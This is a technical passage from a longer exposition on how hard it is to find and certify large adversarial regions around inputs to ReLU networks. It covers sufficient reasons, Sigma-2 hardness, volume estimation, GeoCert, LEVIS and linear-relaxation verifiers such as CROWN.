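If the network puts all 2^k points in the same class, the fixed coordinates alone determine the prediction. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, study such sets of coordinates, called sufficient reasons, as explanations of a model's decisions. Their example is a journal that rejects a paper for having more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points, regardless of its other features. When the starting input is adversarial, a sufficient reason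 describes an adversarial subcube. The largest such subcube around the input comes from its minimum sufficient reason, which fixes the fewest coordinates and so leaves the most free.

Suppose a network with four Boolean inputs predicts the wrong class t exactly when this formula is true:

(x₁ and x₂ and x₃) or (x₁ and not x₃) or (not x₄)

An attack has found the adversarial input (1, 1, 1, 0). These are some of the subcubes around it.

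| Fixed coordinates | Points in the subcube | Adversarial throughout? |
|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 2 | yes |
| x₁, x₂ | 4 | yes |
| x₁, x₃ | 4 | no, (1, 0, 1, 1) is not |
| x₂, x₃ | 4 | no, (0, 1, 1, 1) is not |
| x₄ | 8 | yes |
| none | 16 | no, (0, 1, 1, 1) is not |

Fixing x₁ and x₂ works because the first term is true when x₃ is 1 and the second is true when x₃ is 0. Releasing either coordinate adds one of the counterexamples in the table, so this subcube of 4 points can't grow. The largest such subcube has 8 points and fixes only x₄.

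A region that can't grow may still be far smaller than another region around the same input. Blanc and colleagues use a function that takes an address and a list of data bits and returns the data bit at that address. Take an input with 10 address bits and 1,024 data bits, all of them equal to 1. Fixing every data bit gives a subcube of 2^10 points that can't grow, because releasing any bit would allow the address to point to a 0. Fixing the address and the one bit it points to gives a subcube of 2^1023 points. Releasing coordinates one at a time can't lead from the first subcube to the second.

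### Why the choice is Sigma-2-complete

Barceló and colleagues proved that it is Sigma-2-complete to decide whether a ReLU network's prediction on a Boolean input has a sufficient reason with at most s coordinates. The problem is in Sigma-2 for the same reason as the question about boxes on a grid.

To show that it is also hard for Sigma-2, they start from a problem called Shortest Implicant Core, which Umans had proved Sigma-2-complete. It concerns formulas like the one above, in which "or" joins terms and each term joins variables or their negations with "and". An implicant is a set of variables or negations that makes the formula true whenever all its members are true. The problem is to find the smallest part of a given implicant that is still an implicant. For the formula above and the implicant made up of x₁, x₂ and x₃, the answer is x₁ and x₂. This problem has the "there is" and "for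 all" of Sigma-2 because there must be a choice of members to keep that makes the formula true for all values of the remaining variables.

The obvious translation, building a network that computes the formula and asking for a sufficient reason, fails in the example. No single member of the given implicant is enough, but the network has a sufficient reason consisting only of x₄, which isn't in the implicant. Starting from an input with x₄ = 1 would solve the problem here, but this kind of fix doesn't work in general. In the formula (x₁ and x₂ and x₅) or (x₃ and x₄ and not x₅), the implicant x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ has no smaller core, yet the network has a sufficient reason with three coordinates whichever value x₅ takes.

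Barceló and colleagues therefore ensure that using variables outside the implicant would require fixing too many coordinates. They replace each such variable with s + 1 separate copies, write the formula once for each copy, and require all the resulting formulas to hold. For s = 1, the example becomes two formulas that share x₁, x₂ and x₃, but the first contains x₄ and the second contains a new variable x₄′. Fixing x₄ = 0 now makes only the first formula true. The second is still false if x₁ = 0 and x₄′ = 1, so fixing one coordinate is no longer enough.

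In general, a sufficient reason with at most s coordinates can't include non-shared variables from all s + 1 copies. In a copy where it includes none, only the shared variables can force the formula to be true, so these form an implicant of the original formula. Conversely, an implicant made of shared variables makes every copy true. The last step turns the combined formula into a ReLU network, using gadgets for "and", "or" and "not" much like those in the previous section.

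The same paper compares networks with simpler classifiers.

| Classifier | Checking a sufficient reason | Finding a minimum one |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron (a network with no hidden layers) | in P | in P |
| Decision tree | in P | NP-complete |
| ReLU network | coNP-complete | Sigma-2-complete |

For a perceptron, a greedy method works because the prediction depends on a weighted sum. We can fix the coordinates that support the prediction most, one at a time, until no values of the others can change the class. For a decision tree, choosing the coordinates is NP-complete, even though checking them takes linear time. For a ReLU network, both choosing and checking are hard. Even if checking were instant, no efficient algorithm could find the minimum sufficient reason in every case, unless complexity classes that researchers believe to be different are the same.

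### How far off an approximate answer can be

Dick and Umans (2009), in *Improved inapproximability factors for some Σp2 minimization problems*, state that Shortest Implicant Core is Sigma-2-hard to approximate within a factor of n^(1−c), for any constant c > 0, where n is the size of the problem. They credit this to earlier work by Umans and later improvements to one of its components. The result is almost as strong as it could be, since the whole implicant is always at most n times as long as the shortest core.

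The factor is weaker for networks because the translation copies variables. This can increase the number of inputs from n to about n², and a factor of n is only the square root of n². Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) point out this loss in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* and give a factor of n^(1/2−c) for networks with n inputs. Their proof needs a small repair. It keeps s + 1 copies, which only rules out shortcuts with at most s coordinates, but an approximation algorithm may return more than s. Making as many copies as the implicant has members fixes this, and the number of inputs stays within about n².

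Blanc and colleagues avoid the loss for Boolean circuits, which are networks of "and", "or" and "not" gates. They also have to stop sufficient reasons from using certain variables. A simple way is to replace each of these variables with the parity of a block of new ones (whether the number of 1s in the block is odd or even). Fixing all but one of the bits in a block leaves its parity undetermined, so a sufficient reason would have to include the whole block. Used alone, this method also gives only a factor of n^(1/2−c). Their actual proof uses a disperser, a function that can still produce every output after someone fixes a limited number of its input bits. The disperser needs only a constant multiple of n new variables, which restores the factor n^(1−c). Barceló and colleagues' translation of circuits into ReLU networks leaves the number of inputs unchanged, so the full factor should also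 hold for networks with Boolean inputs, though this is an inference from combining the two papers.

These factors all apply to the number of fixed coordinates, and a small error in that number has a huge effect on volume. Suppose the minimum sufficient reason for a black-and-white image of 784 pixels fixes 10 of them. A method that is off by a factor of 2 fixes 20, and its subcube has 1/1,024 as many points as the largest. A method that is off by a factor of 10 fixes 100, and its subcube is smaller than the largest by a factor of 2^90, or about 10^27. That subcube still leaves 684 pixels free, so it could look quite good to someone who only counted free pixels.

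Knowing an adversarial input doesn't prevent errors of this size. Blanc and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish functions that are constant on the whole cube from functions whose sufficient reasons, at every input, all fix at least a constant fraction of the coordinates. If the constant value is the target class, the largest adversarial subcube is the whole cube in the first case and an exponentially small part of it in the second.

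On the positive side, they show that a randomised algorithm with instant answers from a SAT solver can efficiently find a sufficient reason whose size is at most a constant times C^5, where C is the size of the minimum sufficient reason at the function's worst input. This is interesting in theory, but the bound is weak for images. Even ignoring the constant, C = 4 gives 1,024 coordinates, which is more than the 784 pixels. The bound also depends on the worst input, so the subcube the algorithm finds around a particular input can be much smaller than the largest one there.

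### From subcubes to real-valued boxes

Bassan and colleagues extended the Sigma-2-completeness result to real-valued inputs. In their version, the fixed coordinates keep their exact values, while the others can take any real value or any value within a given distance. Such a region has zero width in every fixed coordinate and therefore zero volume, so it is still not a box in the sense used here. In the network they build for the proof, the only inputs that change the class are isolated points with coordinates 0 and 1, where two scores tie and a fixed rule picks the other class.

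Inflated explanations are one way to give the fixed coordinates some width. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) starts with a sufficient reason and replaces each fixed value with a set of values, such as the interval from 3.4 to 6.6, that can't be extended without allowing another class. If all the sets are intervals, the result is a box. But the box constrains the same coordinates as the original sufficient reason, so it may be far from the largest.

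A small change to the network carries the hardness over to boxes with positive volume. This is again an inference from the Boolean results, but the argument is short. First, the network passes each input y through 2·max(0, y − 1/4) − 2·max(0, y − 3/4). This turns everything from 0 to 1/4 into 0 and everything from 3/4 to 1 into 1, with a straight line in between. Call the results u₁, …, uₙ, and let the margin be

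m = Σᵢ min(uᵢ, 1 − uᵢ) + F(u),

where F is a ReLU network that is never negative and equals 1 or 0 at Boolean points, depending on whether the formula is true or false there. The margin is 0 only if every uᵢ is 0 or 1 and the formula is false. Each Boolean point that makes the formula false therefore sits in the corner of a small cube, with sides of 1/4, that contains no adversarial inputs. Everything else in the unit cube is adversarial.

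In each coordinate, a box that contains a Boolean adversarial input x either reaches the quarter of the interval farthest from x or stops before it. If it stops before that quarter, its width there is less than 3/4, and we can treat the coordinate as fixed. If it reaches that quarter, its width can be as much as 1, and the coordinate is free. The box avoids all the small cubes exactly when the fixed coordinates form a sufficient reason.

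The volume of an adversarial box can therefore get arbitrarily close to (3/4)^s, but not reach it, where s is the size of the minimum sufficient reason. In the four-variable example, fixing x₄ gives a volume of almost 0.75, while fixing x₁ and x₂ gives almost 0.56. So it is Sigma-2-hard to decide whether an adversarial box around a given input can exceed a given volume. Fixing more coordinates than necessary still shrinks the box, though each extra one now removes a quarter of the remaining volume instead of half. Fixing 100 coordinates instead of 10 shrinks the box by a factor of about 180 billion.

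This proof works only if the box must contain x. Otherwise, a box could avoid every small cube by staying strictly between 1/4 and 3/4 in a single coordinate, and its volume could still be almost 1/2. For boxes that can lie anywhere, the arguments above establish only NP-hardness.

### The same structure in robust training

Training a network to resist attacks has the same two levels. The problem is to decide whether some choice of weights gives every input near x₀ the same class. Marro and Lombardi proved that this is Sigma-2-complete, even for a single input x₀. Their proof starts from the problem of deciding whether some setting of one group of variables makes a logic formula true for every setting of a second group. They build a network whose weights represent the first group and whose input represents the second.

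An attacker only has to find one bad input, which is an NP problem, so in the worst case the defender has the harder task. Marro and Lombardi suggest that this helps explain why researchers have broken so many proposed defences. They also point out that logic problems with the two-level form are much harder to solve in practice than ordinary satisfiability problems. But they built their networks for the proof and did not try to show that training is likely to produce such networks.

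Another result in the same paper is closer to choosing a region. Marro and Lombardi describe a defence called Counter-Attack, which attacks each input to check whether a change of at most ε would alter the predicted class. If that attack is exact, an attacker can only get a misclassified input past the defence if every input within ε of it has the same wrong class. The attacker therefore needs an adversarial region of a fixed size. Moving the original input by ε or less cannot work, because the original, which has a different class, would still be within ε of the new input. If the attacker can make larger changes, a suitable input may exist, but finding it is Sigma-2-hard.

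## How the region's shape affects what can be measured and optimised

The hardness results so far are mostly about boxes, but an adversarial region can also be a ball, an ellipsoid, a polyhedron or any other connected set. The shape determines whether we can compute the region's volume and whether we can find the largest region of that shape.

Shapes are simplest to compare inside one linear piece of the network. The difference between the target class's score and each other class's score is linear there, so the adversarial inputs in the piece form a polyhedron. We can write it as Ax ≤ b, where x has d coordinates and A has a row for each hidden unit, each competing class and each side of the allowed perturbation set.

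| Shape | Volume | Finding the largest one in Ax ≤ b |
|---|---|---|
| Ball with a fixed centre | formula in the radius | one division per row |
| Ball with a free centre | formula in the radius | linear program |
| Box | product of the widths | concave program |
| Rotated box | product of the side lengths | non-convex problem |
| Ellipsoid | formula with a determinant | convex program |
| Polyhedron | #P-hard to compute exactly | nothing to search for, since Ax ≤ b is the largest |

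### Measuring a polyhedron

Dyer and Frieze proved in 1988 that computing the exact volume of a polyhedron is #P-hard. Gunluk (2026) points out in *Deterministic Volume Estimation of Truncated Hypercubes* that this is true even for a unit cube cut by a single inequality a₁x₁ + … + a_d x_d ≤ b with whole-number coefficients.

Even a classifier with no hidden units can have an adversarial set of this shape. If its margin is b − (a₁x₁ + … + a_d x_d), the adversarial inputs in the unit cube are exactly those on one side of the cut. Checking a box and finding the largest box are both easy for this classifier, but computing the volume of its adversarial set is #P-hard.

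For positive coefficients, a standard formula computes the volume by summing over the corners of the cube that satisfy the inequality. Each such corner v contributes (b − a·v)^d, with a minus sign if v has an odd number of 1s, and the sum is divided by d!·a₁·…·a_d. For x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.5, three corners qualify, and the area is (1.5² − 0.5² − 0.5²)/2 = 0.875. With 784 pixels, the sum can have up to 2^784 terms.

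Approximating the volume is much easier if we accept some chance of failure. *Some Algorithmic Problems in Polytope Theory* describes a randomised algorithm by Dyer, Frieze and Kannan that, with probability at least 3/4, estimates the volume to within a factor of 1 ± ε of its true value. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the input and in 1/ε.

Sampling random points in a box around the polyhedron and counting how many land inside is a poor way to estimate its volume in high dimensions, because very few points may land inside. The ten-dimensional diamond |x₁| + … + |x₁₀| ≤ 1, for example, fills only one part in 3,628,800 of the smallest box around it. A better method starts with a small ball inside the polyhedron and grows it in stages, keeping only the part inside the polyhedron, so that each stage has at most about twice the volume of the last. It uses points from a random walk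 to estimate the ratio between the volumes of neighbouring stages, then multiplies the starting ball's volume by these ratios to estimate the polyhedron's volume.

Deterministic algorithms do much worse when they can only test whether a given point lies in the convex body. Gunluk recounts that they then need exponential time to get within even a polynomial factor of the volume. Gunluk's deterministic algorithm avoids this limit because it uses the constraints directly. It counts points on a fine grid to approximate the volume of a cube cut by k constraints of a special kind. But the exponent in its running time grows with k², and a linear piece can have a constraint for every hidden unit.

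*A Fast and Practical Method to Estimate Volumes of Convex Polytopes* (2014) reported that existing algorithms could only handle polyhedra of around 10 dimensions in reasonable time, and proposed a randomised estimator instead.

These guarantees require a convex region, and the adversarial set of a whole network usually isn't convex. The 3-SAT network from the previous section has an adversarial set of positive volume exactly when the formula has a solution. Approximating either that volume or the number of adversarial inputs on a grid to within any factor would therefore solve 3-SAT.

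### The largest box inside one piece

A box with lower ends l and upper ends u lies inside the polyhedron if all its 2^d corners satisfy Ax ≤ b. Listing the corners is hopeless for an image, but Behroozi (2019), in *Largest Inscribed Rectangles in Geometric Convex Sets*, uses a formulation that avoids it. The left side of each inequality is highest at the corner that takes uⱼ where the coefficient is positive and lⱼ where it is negative. Let A⁺ contain the positive entries of A and A⁻ the sizes of the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. The largest box is then the solution to

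maximise Σⱼ log(uⱼ − lⱼ)

subject to A⁺u − A⁻l ≤ b.

This needs only one constraint for each row of A. The constraints are linear in l and u, and taking the logarithm turns the product of the widths into a concave sum without changing which box is largest. Any local maximum is therefore also the global maximum, and standard interior-point methods can solve the problem efficiently.

In the quadrant of the diamond where both coordinates are positive, the rows are −x₁ ≤ 0, −x₂ ≤ 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1. The program's constraints are l₁ ≥ 0, l₂ ≥ 0 and u₁ + u₂ ≤ 1, and its solution is the box [0, 1/2] × [0, 1/2].

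The whole diamond is also convex, so we can run the same program on it with four rows. The program does not get stuck at the long flat box of area 0.75, even though no side of the box can move outward on its own. The program can change all the sides at once, and shortening the long sides slightly while lengthening the short ones increases the area.

Letting the box rotate makes the problem much harder. Behroozi's formulation for rotated boxes is non-convex because it has to keep the edges at right angles, and it has a constraint for each of the 2^d corners. But rotation can help a lot. A rotated box can fill the two-dimensional diamond exactly, for example, since the diamond is a square turned by 45 degrees.

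Ellipsoids can tilt without causing this problem. An ellipsoid with centre c consists of the points c + Bz, where B is a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues and z has length at most 1. Its volume is the determinant of B times the volume of the unit ball. Each row aᵢ of A gives the constraint ‖Baᵢ‖ + aᵢ·c ≤ bᵢ, and maximising the logarithm of the determinant under these constraints is a convex problem. The blog post *Maximum volume inscribed ellipsoid* works through a three-dimensional example based on Boyd and Vandenberghe's textbook *Convex Optimization*. For a ball with a free centre, the constraint is aᵢ·c + r‖aᵢ‖ ≤ bᵢ, which is linear in c and the radius r. Skaf (2005) gives a short program for this problem on a four-sided polygon.

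The explicit inequalities matter because, according to *Concentration phenomena in high dimensional geometry* (2013), no known randomised polynomial-time algorithm closely approximates the largest ellipsoid in a general convex body.

### What a box leaves out

Boxes are convenient, but they can fit a region poorly. In d dimensions, the diamond |x₁| + … + |x_d| ≤ 1 has volume 2^d/d!. The widths of any box inside it add up to at most 2, by the same argument as in two dimensions. Their product is largest when they all equal 2/d, so the largest box has volume (2/d)^d and fills a fraction d!/d^d of the diamond.

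The largest ellipsoid in the diamond is a ball of radius 1/√d, because the diamond is symmetric in every coordinate. The ball fills far more of the diamond's volume than the box does, but both fill almost none of it in high dimensions.

| Dimensions | Share held by the largest box | Share held by the largest ellipsoid |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.00036 | 0.09 |
| 784 | about 10^−339 | about 10^−93 |

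These losses come only from the shape, so even an algorithm that found the best box in 784 dimensions and proved it correct would miss almost all of the diamond.

For some convex sets, the largest axis-aligned box covers an even smaller share than it does for the diamond. Take the strip in the unit square where x₁ and x₂ differ by at most 0.01, which has an area of about 0.02. The widths of a box inside the strip add up to at most 0.02, so its area is at most 0.0001, or 0.5% of the strip. This share approaches zero as the strip gets thinner. If the box may rotate, Behroozi cites a result by Hadwiger that some box always fills at least 1/d^d of a d-dimensional convex body, though this bound is very small in high dimensions.

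Using several boxes recovers some of the lost volume. Torrisi, Bemporad and Filippi (2003), in *Inner and Outer Approximations of Polytopes Using Boxes*, start with one box inside a polyhedron and then fill the remaining parts recursively. In the two-dimensional diamond, if we always take the largest box in each leftover triangle, one box covers 50% of the area, 5 boxes cover 75% and 17 boxes cover 87.5%. Another option is to grow a box into a polyhedron, but this gives up the easy volume formula.

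### Why the box program fails across pieces

The concave program depends on the fact that if two boxes lie inside a polyhedron, so does the box whose ends are the averages of theirs. A union of linear pieces can lack this property. For example, suppose a network has one input x between −3 and 3 and the margin |x| − 1. The intervals from −3 to −1 and from 1 to 3 are both adversarial (ignoring the ties at −1 and 1), but averaging their ends gives the interval from −1 to 1, which contains no adversarial inputs.

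With d inputs and the margin min(|x₁|, …, |x_d|) − 1, there are 2^d separate adversarial boxes, one for each combination of signs. An algorithm that gradually improves a candidate box stays in the adversarial box where it started. The adversarial boxes are all the same size in this example, but they can differ in other networks, and the hardness results in the previous section show that no efficient algorithm always finds the best one.

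Running the program on every piece would take too long, and it would miss boxes that span several pieces, as the largest box in the diamond does. To include those boxes, we would need a condition for every piece the box might touch, requiring the part of the box inside that piece to be adversarial. Each condition must hold for every input in a set that depends on l and u. Linear programming duality can turn it into ordinary inequalities, but these multiply l and u by other unknowns, so the problem is no longer convex. There can also be exponentially many conditions.

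### Balls with a fixed centre

Once we fix the centre of a ball, we only have to choose its radius. The largest radius is the distance from the centre to the nearest input that is not adversarial, or to the edge of the allowed perturbation set if that is closer. With a complete verifier we can find it by bisection, a method that Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) describe in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*. Ten calls to the verifier narrow a range of length 1 to about 0.001. For boxes, we may still be unable to find the best one around a given input, even with a complete verifier.

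The drawback of a ball is that the tightest direction limits all the others. Suppose one pixel can change by at most 0.01 up or down, while the other 783 can each change by up to 0.5, all independently. A ball that limits the largest change in any coordinate is a cube, and here its sides can be at most 0.02 long. The largest box, whose sides can differ in length, has 50^783 (about 10^1330) times the volume.

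The methods below look for safe balls, but they work around an adversarial input too.

#### GeoCert's search through neighbouring pieces

Inside one polyhedron, the radius is the smallest value of (bᵢ − aᵢ·x₀)/‖aᵢ‖* over the rows of A. The norm ‖·‖* depends on how we measure distance. If distance is the largest change in any coordinate, ‖aᵢ‖* is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients in aᵢ.

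*Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis, 2019) extends this to all the pieces a ball reaches, using an algorithm called GeoCert. GeoCert starts in the piece that contains the centre and queues that piece's walls by distance from the centre. It then repeatedly takes the nearest wall from the queue. If the predicted class changes at that wall, the search stops and the wall's distance is the radius. Otherwise, GeoCert enters the piece on the other side and adds its walls to the queue.

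In the diamond example, GeoCert starts from the centre (0.3, 0.2) and measures distance by the largest change in either coordinate. The first piece has walls at x₂ = 0 and x₁ = 0, at distances 0.2 and 0.3, and the edge of the diamond, where x₁ + x₂ = 1, is at distance 0.25. GeoCert first crosses the nearest wall, x₂ = 0, into the piece below, whose other walls are at distances 0.3 and 0.45. The nearest remaining wall is the edge of the diamond, so the search ends with a radius of 0.25 after entering two of the four pieces.

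This works because neighbouring pieces of a ReLU network share a complete face, and crossing that face normally switches just one hidden unit. Jordan and colleagues show that, when pieces fit together this way, the boundary of their union has at most as many flat parts as the pieces have inequalities in total. The boundary of a union of arbitrary polyhedra can have far more. They construct k slabs in d dimensions, each with only two inequalities, whose union has a boundary with on the order of k^(d−1) flat parts.

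The number of pieces can still be exponential, so GeoCert uses a lower bound on distance to visit fewer of them. The score gap at a point and a limit on how fast it can fall give a minimum distance to the class boundary, as with the small region around a known adversarial input. GeoCert adds this distance to the value that sets a wall's place in the queue, which postpones walls where the network is still confident. On a network with two hidden layers of 20 units, trained on all ten handwritten digits, this cut the average number of pieces visited from 90.3 to 27.5. On one with hidden layers of 10, 50 and 10 units, the average fell from 17.1 to 9.7.

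These numbers are much smaller than the worst case. But the networks were small, and the researchers trained those in the timing tests with a penalty on large weights, which may have kept the number of nearby pieces low.

#### Mixed-integer programming and LEVIS

A mixed-integer program can also find the nearest violating input. It gives each hidden unit a variable that is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off, encodes the network as linear constraints, and minimises the distance from the centre to that input. It solves for a single input, so it suits a fixed-centre ball better than a free box.

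Jordan and colleagues compared GeoCert with mixed-integer programming on networks that distinguish 1s from 7s. Both gave the same exact radii, but mixed-integer programming was faster. With 40 hidden units and distance measured by the largest change to any pixel, it averaged 0.7 seconds and GeoCert averaged 4.0. GeoCert has the advantage of providing a valid lower bound on the radius throughout its run. On a network with 60 hidden units, neither method finished within five minutes, and GeoCert had the larger lower bound in every example. That comparison somewhat favours GeoCert, because the mixed-integer method tested only the radii 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and so on.

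*LEVIS* (Chehade, Li and colleagues, 2024) speeds up the mixed-integer approach. The first step replaces each on-off variable with two non-negative numbers p and q, where p − q is the unit's input and p is its output. Requiring p·q to be almost 0 forces one of them to be nearly 0, which reproduces the ReLU. An ordinary nonlinear solver can handle this version. The second step uses on-off variables only for the units the first step left undecided. For a network with 894 units, the time per image fell from 10.5 to 1.3 seconds for handwritten digits and from 17.5 to 6.0 seconds for small colour photographs.

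The faster method finds the true optimum only if the on-off states found in the first step are right. If they are wrong, the solver may miss the nearest violation and return a ball that is too large to be entirely adversarial. The measured gap from the optimum was at most 0.004, but a certified region would still need a separate check.

LEVIS also moves the centre. It finds violating points in several directions, takes their average as the new centre and repeats until the radius settles. On small networks with three inputs, which predict power flows in an electricity grid, the final radii were 3 to 9 times those of the baselines, so the volumes were 27 to 729 times as large. Chehade and colleagues prove that the final ball touches the boundary at two nearly opposite points, but it may not be the largest. For example, a ball in the neck of an hourglass-shaped region touches both sides, although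 a larger ball would fit in either bulb. A second version of LEVIS collects many balls instead of one.

How we measure distance determines the shape of the ball, and the best choice depends on the boundary. For a power-flow network, Chehade and colleagues report fixed-centre radii of 16.24 for a cube, 28.12 for an ordinary ball and 47.28 for an octahedron, which limits the sum of the changes. The octahedron therefore has about four times the volume of the cube. We would expect roughly this result if the nearest boundary were a flat wall facing a corner of the cube. If the wall faced a side, all three radii would be equal and the cube would have six times the volume of the octahedron.

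#### Approximating the radius

Weng and colleagues proved that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a radius within a factor of about ln n of the best one for a network with n hidden units. Their result applies when distance is the sum of the absolute changes to the input.

The proof starts from the set cover problem, which is to choose as few of d given sets as possible so that together they contain all n elements. The network has one input for each set, and all inputs start at 0. It converts each input into a number that is positive only if the input is above 1 − 1/d. For each element, the network takes the maximum of these numbers over the sets that contain it, and its output is the minimum over all elements. The output is positive only if the inputs above 1 − 1/d correspond to sets that cover all the elements. If the smallest cover has k sets, the smallest total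 change to the inputs that makes the output positive is therefore between k(1 − 1/d) and k. A good approximation of this change would give an equally good approximation of the smallest cover, which is known to be hard to approximate within a factor of about ln n.

The proof counts each maximum as one hidden unit. Building the maxima from ReLUs takes more units, but this changes the factor only by a constant. Weng and colleagues also derived a stronger bound on the running time, but that proof assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

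Adapting the 3-SAT network shows that approximation is hard even within factors much larger than the logarithmic one. We shrink the network's cube to a side of 10^−6 around the original input and add a second adversarial area that begins at distance 1. If the formula has a solution, a change of less than 10^−6 in each coordinate reaches an adversarial input. If it has none, the smallest change that does so is about 1. An efficient algorithm that was always within a factor of 100,000 could tell these cases apart and so solve 3-SAT. A smaller cube extends the argument to larger factors. This is an inference from the earlier construction, not a result in the paper.

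On trained networks, though, fast bounds on the radius can be much tighter than the worst case suggests. In Jordan and colleagues' tests with 1s and 7s, Weng and colleagues' Fast-Lip algorithm certified about 70% of the exact radius in a hundredth of a second when distance was measured as the largest change in any pixel.

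## Replacing the exact check with linear bounds

An exact check is slow because each hidden unit that can be either on or off inside the box may double the number of cases. A linear relaxation avoids this case splitting by enclosing the output of each such unit between straight lines. This produces a linear function that lies below the margin everywhere in the box, and finding its lowest value there takes one multiplication per coordinate.

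### Enclosing a ReLU between lines

Suppose a hidden unit receives the number t and outputs y = max(0, t), and that t stays between l and u for every input in the box. If l is at least 0, the unit is always on and y = t. If u is at most 0, it is always off and y = 0. Only units with l < 0 < u need a relaxation, and researchers call these units unstable. The tightest enclosure with straight sides is a triangle:

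y ≥ 0, y ≥ t, y ≤ u(t − l)/(u − l).

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u).

Using both lower lines for every unit requires a linear program, which is slow to solve for a large network. The closely related methods DeepPoly and CROWN keep the upper line and a single lower line y ≥ λt. They usually take λ = 1 if u is greater than −l and λ = 0 otherwise, because this leaves the smaller area between the lines. Every λ from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, and a refinement called α-CROWN adjusts the λ values by gradient ascent to raise the final bound.

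### From the output back to the input

With two classes, the margin is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs plus a constant. To bound it from below, we replace each output that has a positive weight with its lower line and each output that has a negative weight with its upper line. The result is linear in the numbers that the last hidden layer receives, and these are weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs. We can therefore repeat the step one layer further back. This procedure, called back-substitution, ends at the network's input with a function

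L(x) = a·x + b ≤ m(x) for every x in the box.

If the target class has several competitors, each has its own L, and every L must be positive. We use the same procedure to compute l and u for each hidden unit in turn, starting with the first layer.

As on a single linear piece, the lowest value of L is at a corner of the box. With centre c and half-widths r, it is

a·c + b − Σⱼ |aⱼ| rⱼ.

In the diamond example, take the box [−0.2, 1] × [−0.2, 1]. All four hidden units are unstable there, and all have negative weights, so we need only the upper lines. The upper line for max(0, x₁) is (x₁ + 0.2)/1.2. For max(0, −x₁), the number t runs from −1 to 0.2, so the upper line is (1 − x₁)/6. These two add up to 1/3 + (2/3)x₁, and the second coordinate contributes the same expression in x₂. Subtracting everything from 1 gives

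L(x) = 1/3 − (2/3)(x₁ + x₂).

The centre is (0.4, 0.4) and the half-widths are 0.6, so the lowest value of L on the box is −8/15 + 1/3 − 4/5 = −1. It occurs at the corner (1, 1), where the true margin is also −1, so the method is right to reject this box. The bound is loose elsewhere, for example at the origin, where L is 1/3 and the margin is 1.

L is still useful when the box fails the check. In this example, L is positive wherever x₁ + x₂ < 1/2, which proves that this part of the box is adversarial. Methods that shrink a rejected box also use L to decide which sides to move.

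### Errors in one direction only

If the lowest value of L is positive, the margin is positive throughout the box, so an accepted region is truly adversarial. If the lowest value is zero or negative, the box may or may not be adversarial. The diamond doesn't show this, because its lowest margin on any box is at a corner and L happens to be exact at the corners. A network with one input does:

m(x) = 0.1 + max(0, x + 1/2) − max(0, x − 1/2), for x between −1 and 1.

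The first ReLU is never smaller than the second, so the margin is always at least 0.1 and the whole interval is adversarial. The relaxation ignores this relationship because it bounds each ReLU separately. It replaces the first with its lower line x + 1/2 and the second with its upper line (x + 1)/4, which gives L(x) = 0.35 + 0.75x. The lowest value of L on the interval is −0.4, so the method rejects the interval. The best possible slope for the lower line, λ = 1/4, raises the bound only to −0.025, and the full triangle relaxation gives no better bound.

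Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, built convolutional networks from many pairs of this kind to strain verifiers. Unless P equals NP, no fast method can always avoid errors like this. Estimating the lowest margin of the 3-SAT network with an error below 1/2 is already hard, so every fast lower bound must be at least 1/2 too low on some networks. A search that accepts only what the relaxation can prove will therefore tend to return regions smaller than the true ones.

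The errors shrink as the box shrinks. The gap between the upper line and the ReLU is largest at t = 0, where it equals −ul/(u − l), which is at most a quarter of the range u − l. A smaller box narrows the range and so reduces this gap, which disappears once the unit no longer switches within the box. In deeper layers the ranges include errors from earlier layers, but those shrink too. Any input with a positive margin therefore has some small box around it that the relaxation can certify.

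### Why optimising through the bound gets stuck

The linear bounds change as the box changes. This makes it hard to replace the trial and error with an optimiser that moves the sides of the box to increase its volume while keeping the lowest value of L positive.

On the interval from −1 to v, the first unit of the one-input network has u < −l when v is slightly below 0, so the standard rule picks the lower line y ≥ 0 and the bound is 0.1. When v is slightly above 0, the rule switches to y ≥ x + 1/2 and the bound drops to −0.4. The true lowest margin is 0.1 in both cases. The bound is flat on either side of the jump, so its gradient is zero there and doesn't indicate that the drop is near or how to reverse it. An optimiser that increased v would stop at 0 and return half of the adversarial interval.

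Choosing λ by optimisation removes this jump, but every step of the search then requires another optimisation. Deep networks have a second problem: moving one side of the box changes the ranges in the first layer, which change the lines and ranges in all later layers. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović and colleagues studied these effects when training networks to satisfy such bounds, and identified discontinuity and sensitivity as reasons why tighter relaxations often produce worse networks than crude interval bounds. Enlarging a box is a different task, but it means optimising the same kind of function.

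### Recovering precision by branch and bound

If the relaxation fails on a box, a verifier can divide the problem and check each part. For the one-input network, it can split the interval at −1/2, where the first unit switches. On the left part both units are off, and the margin is exactly 0.1. On the right part the first unit is always on, so the relaxation gives L(x) = 0.1 + (2/3)(x + 1/2), whose lowest value is also 0.1. Both parts pass, so the whole interval is adversarial.

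Branch and bound keeps splitting the problem until every part passes or the verifier finds a counterexample. When the network has few inputs, verifiers split the input box. For images, they usually split on a hidden unit, treating "on" and "off" as separate subproblems. Once every unstable unit is fixed, a linear program settles the subproblem, so the method always reaches a decision. However, it can still take exponential time in the worst case.

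The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, runs many subproblems at once on a graphics processor. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number it needs by also using L to shrink each subproblem. Inputs with L(x) > 0 are already verified, so the method trims each subproblem to the smallest box that contains the inputs with L(x) ≤ 0.

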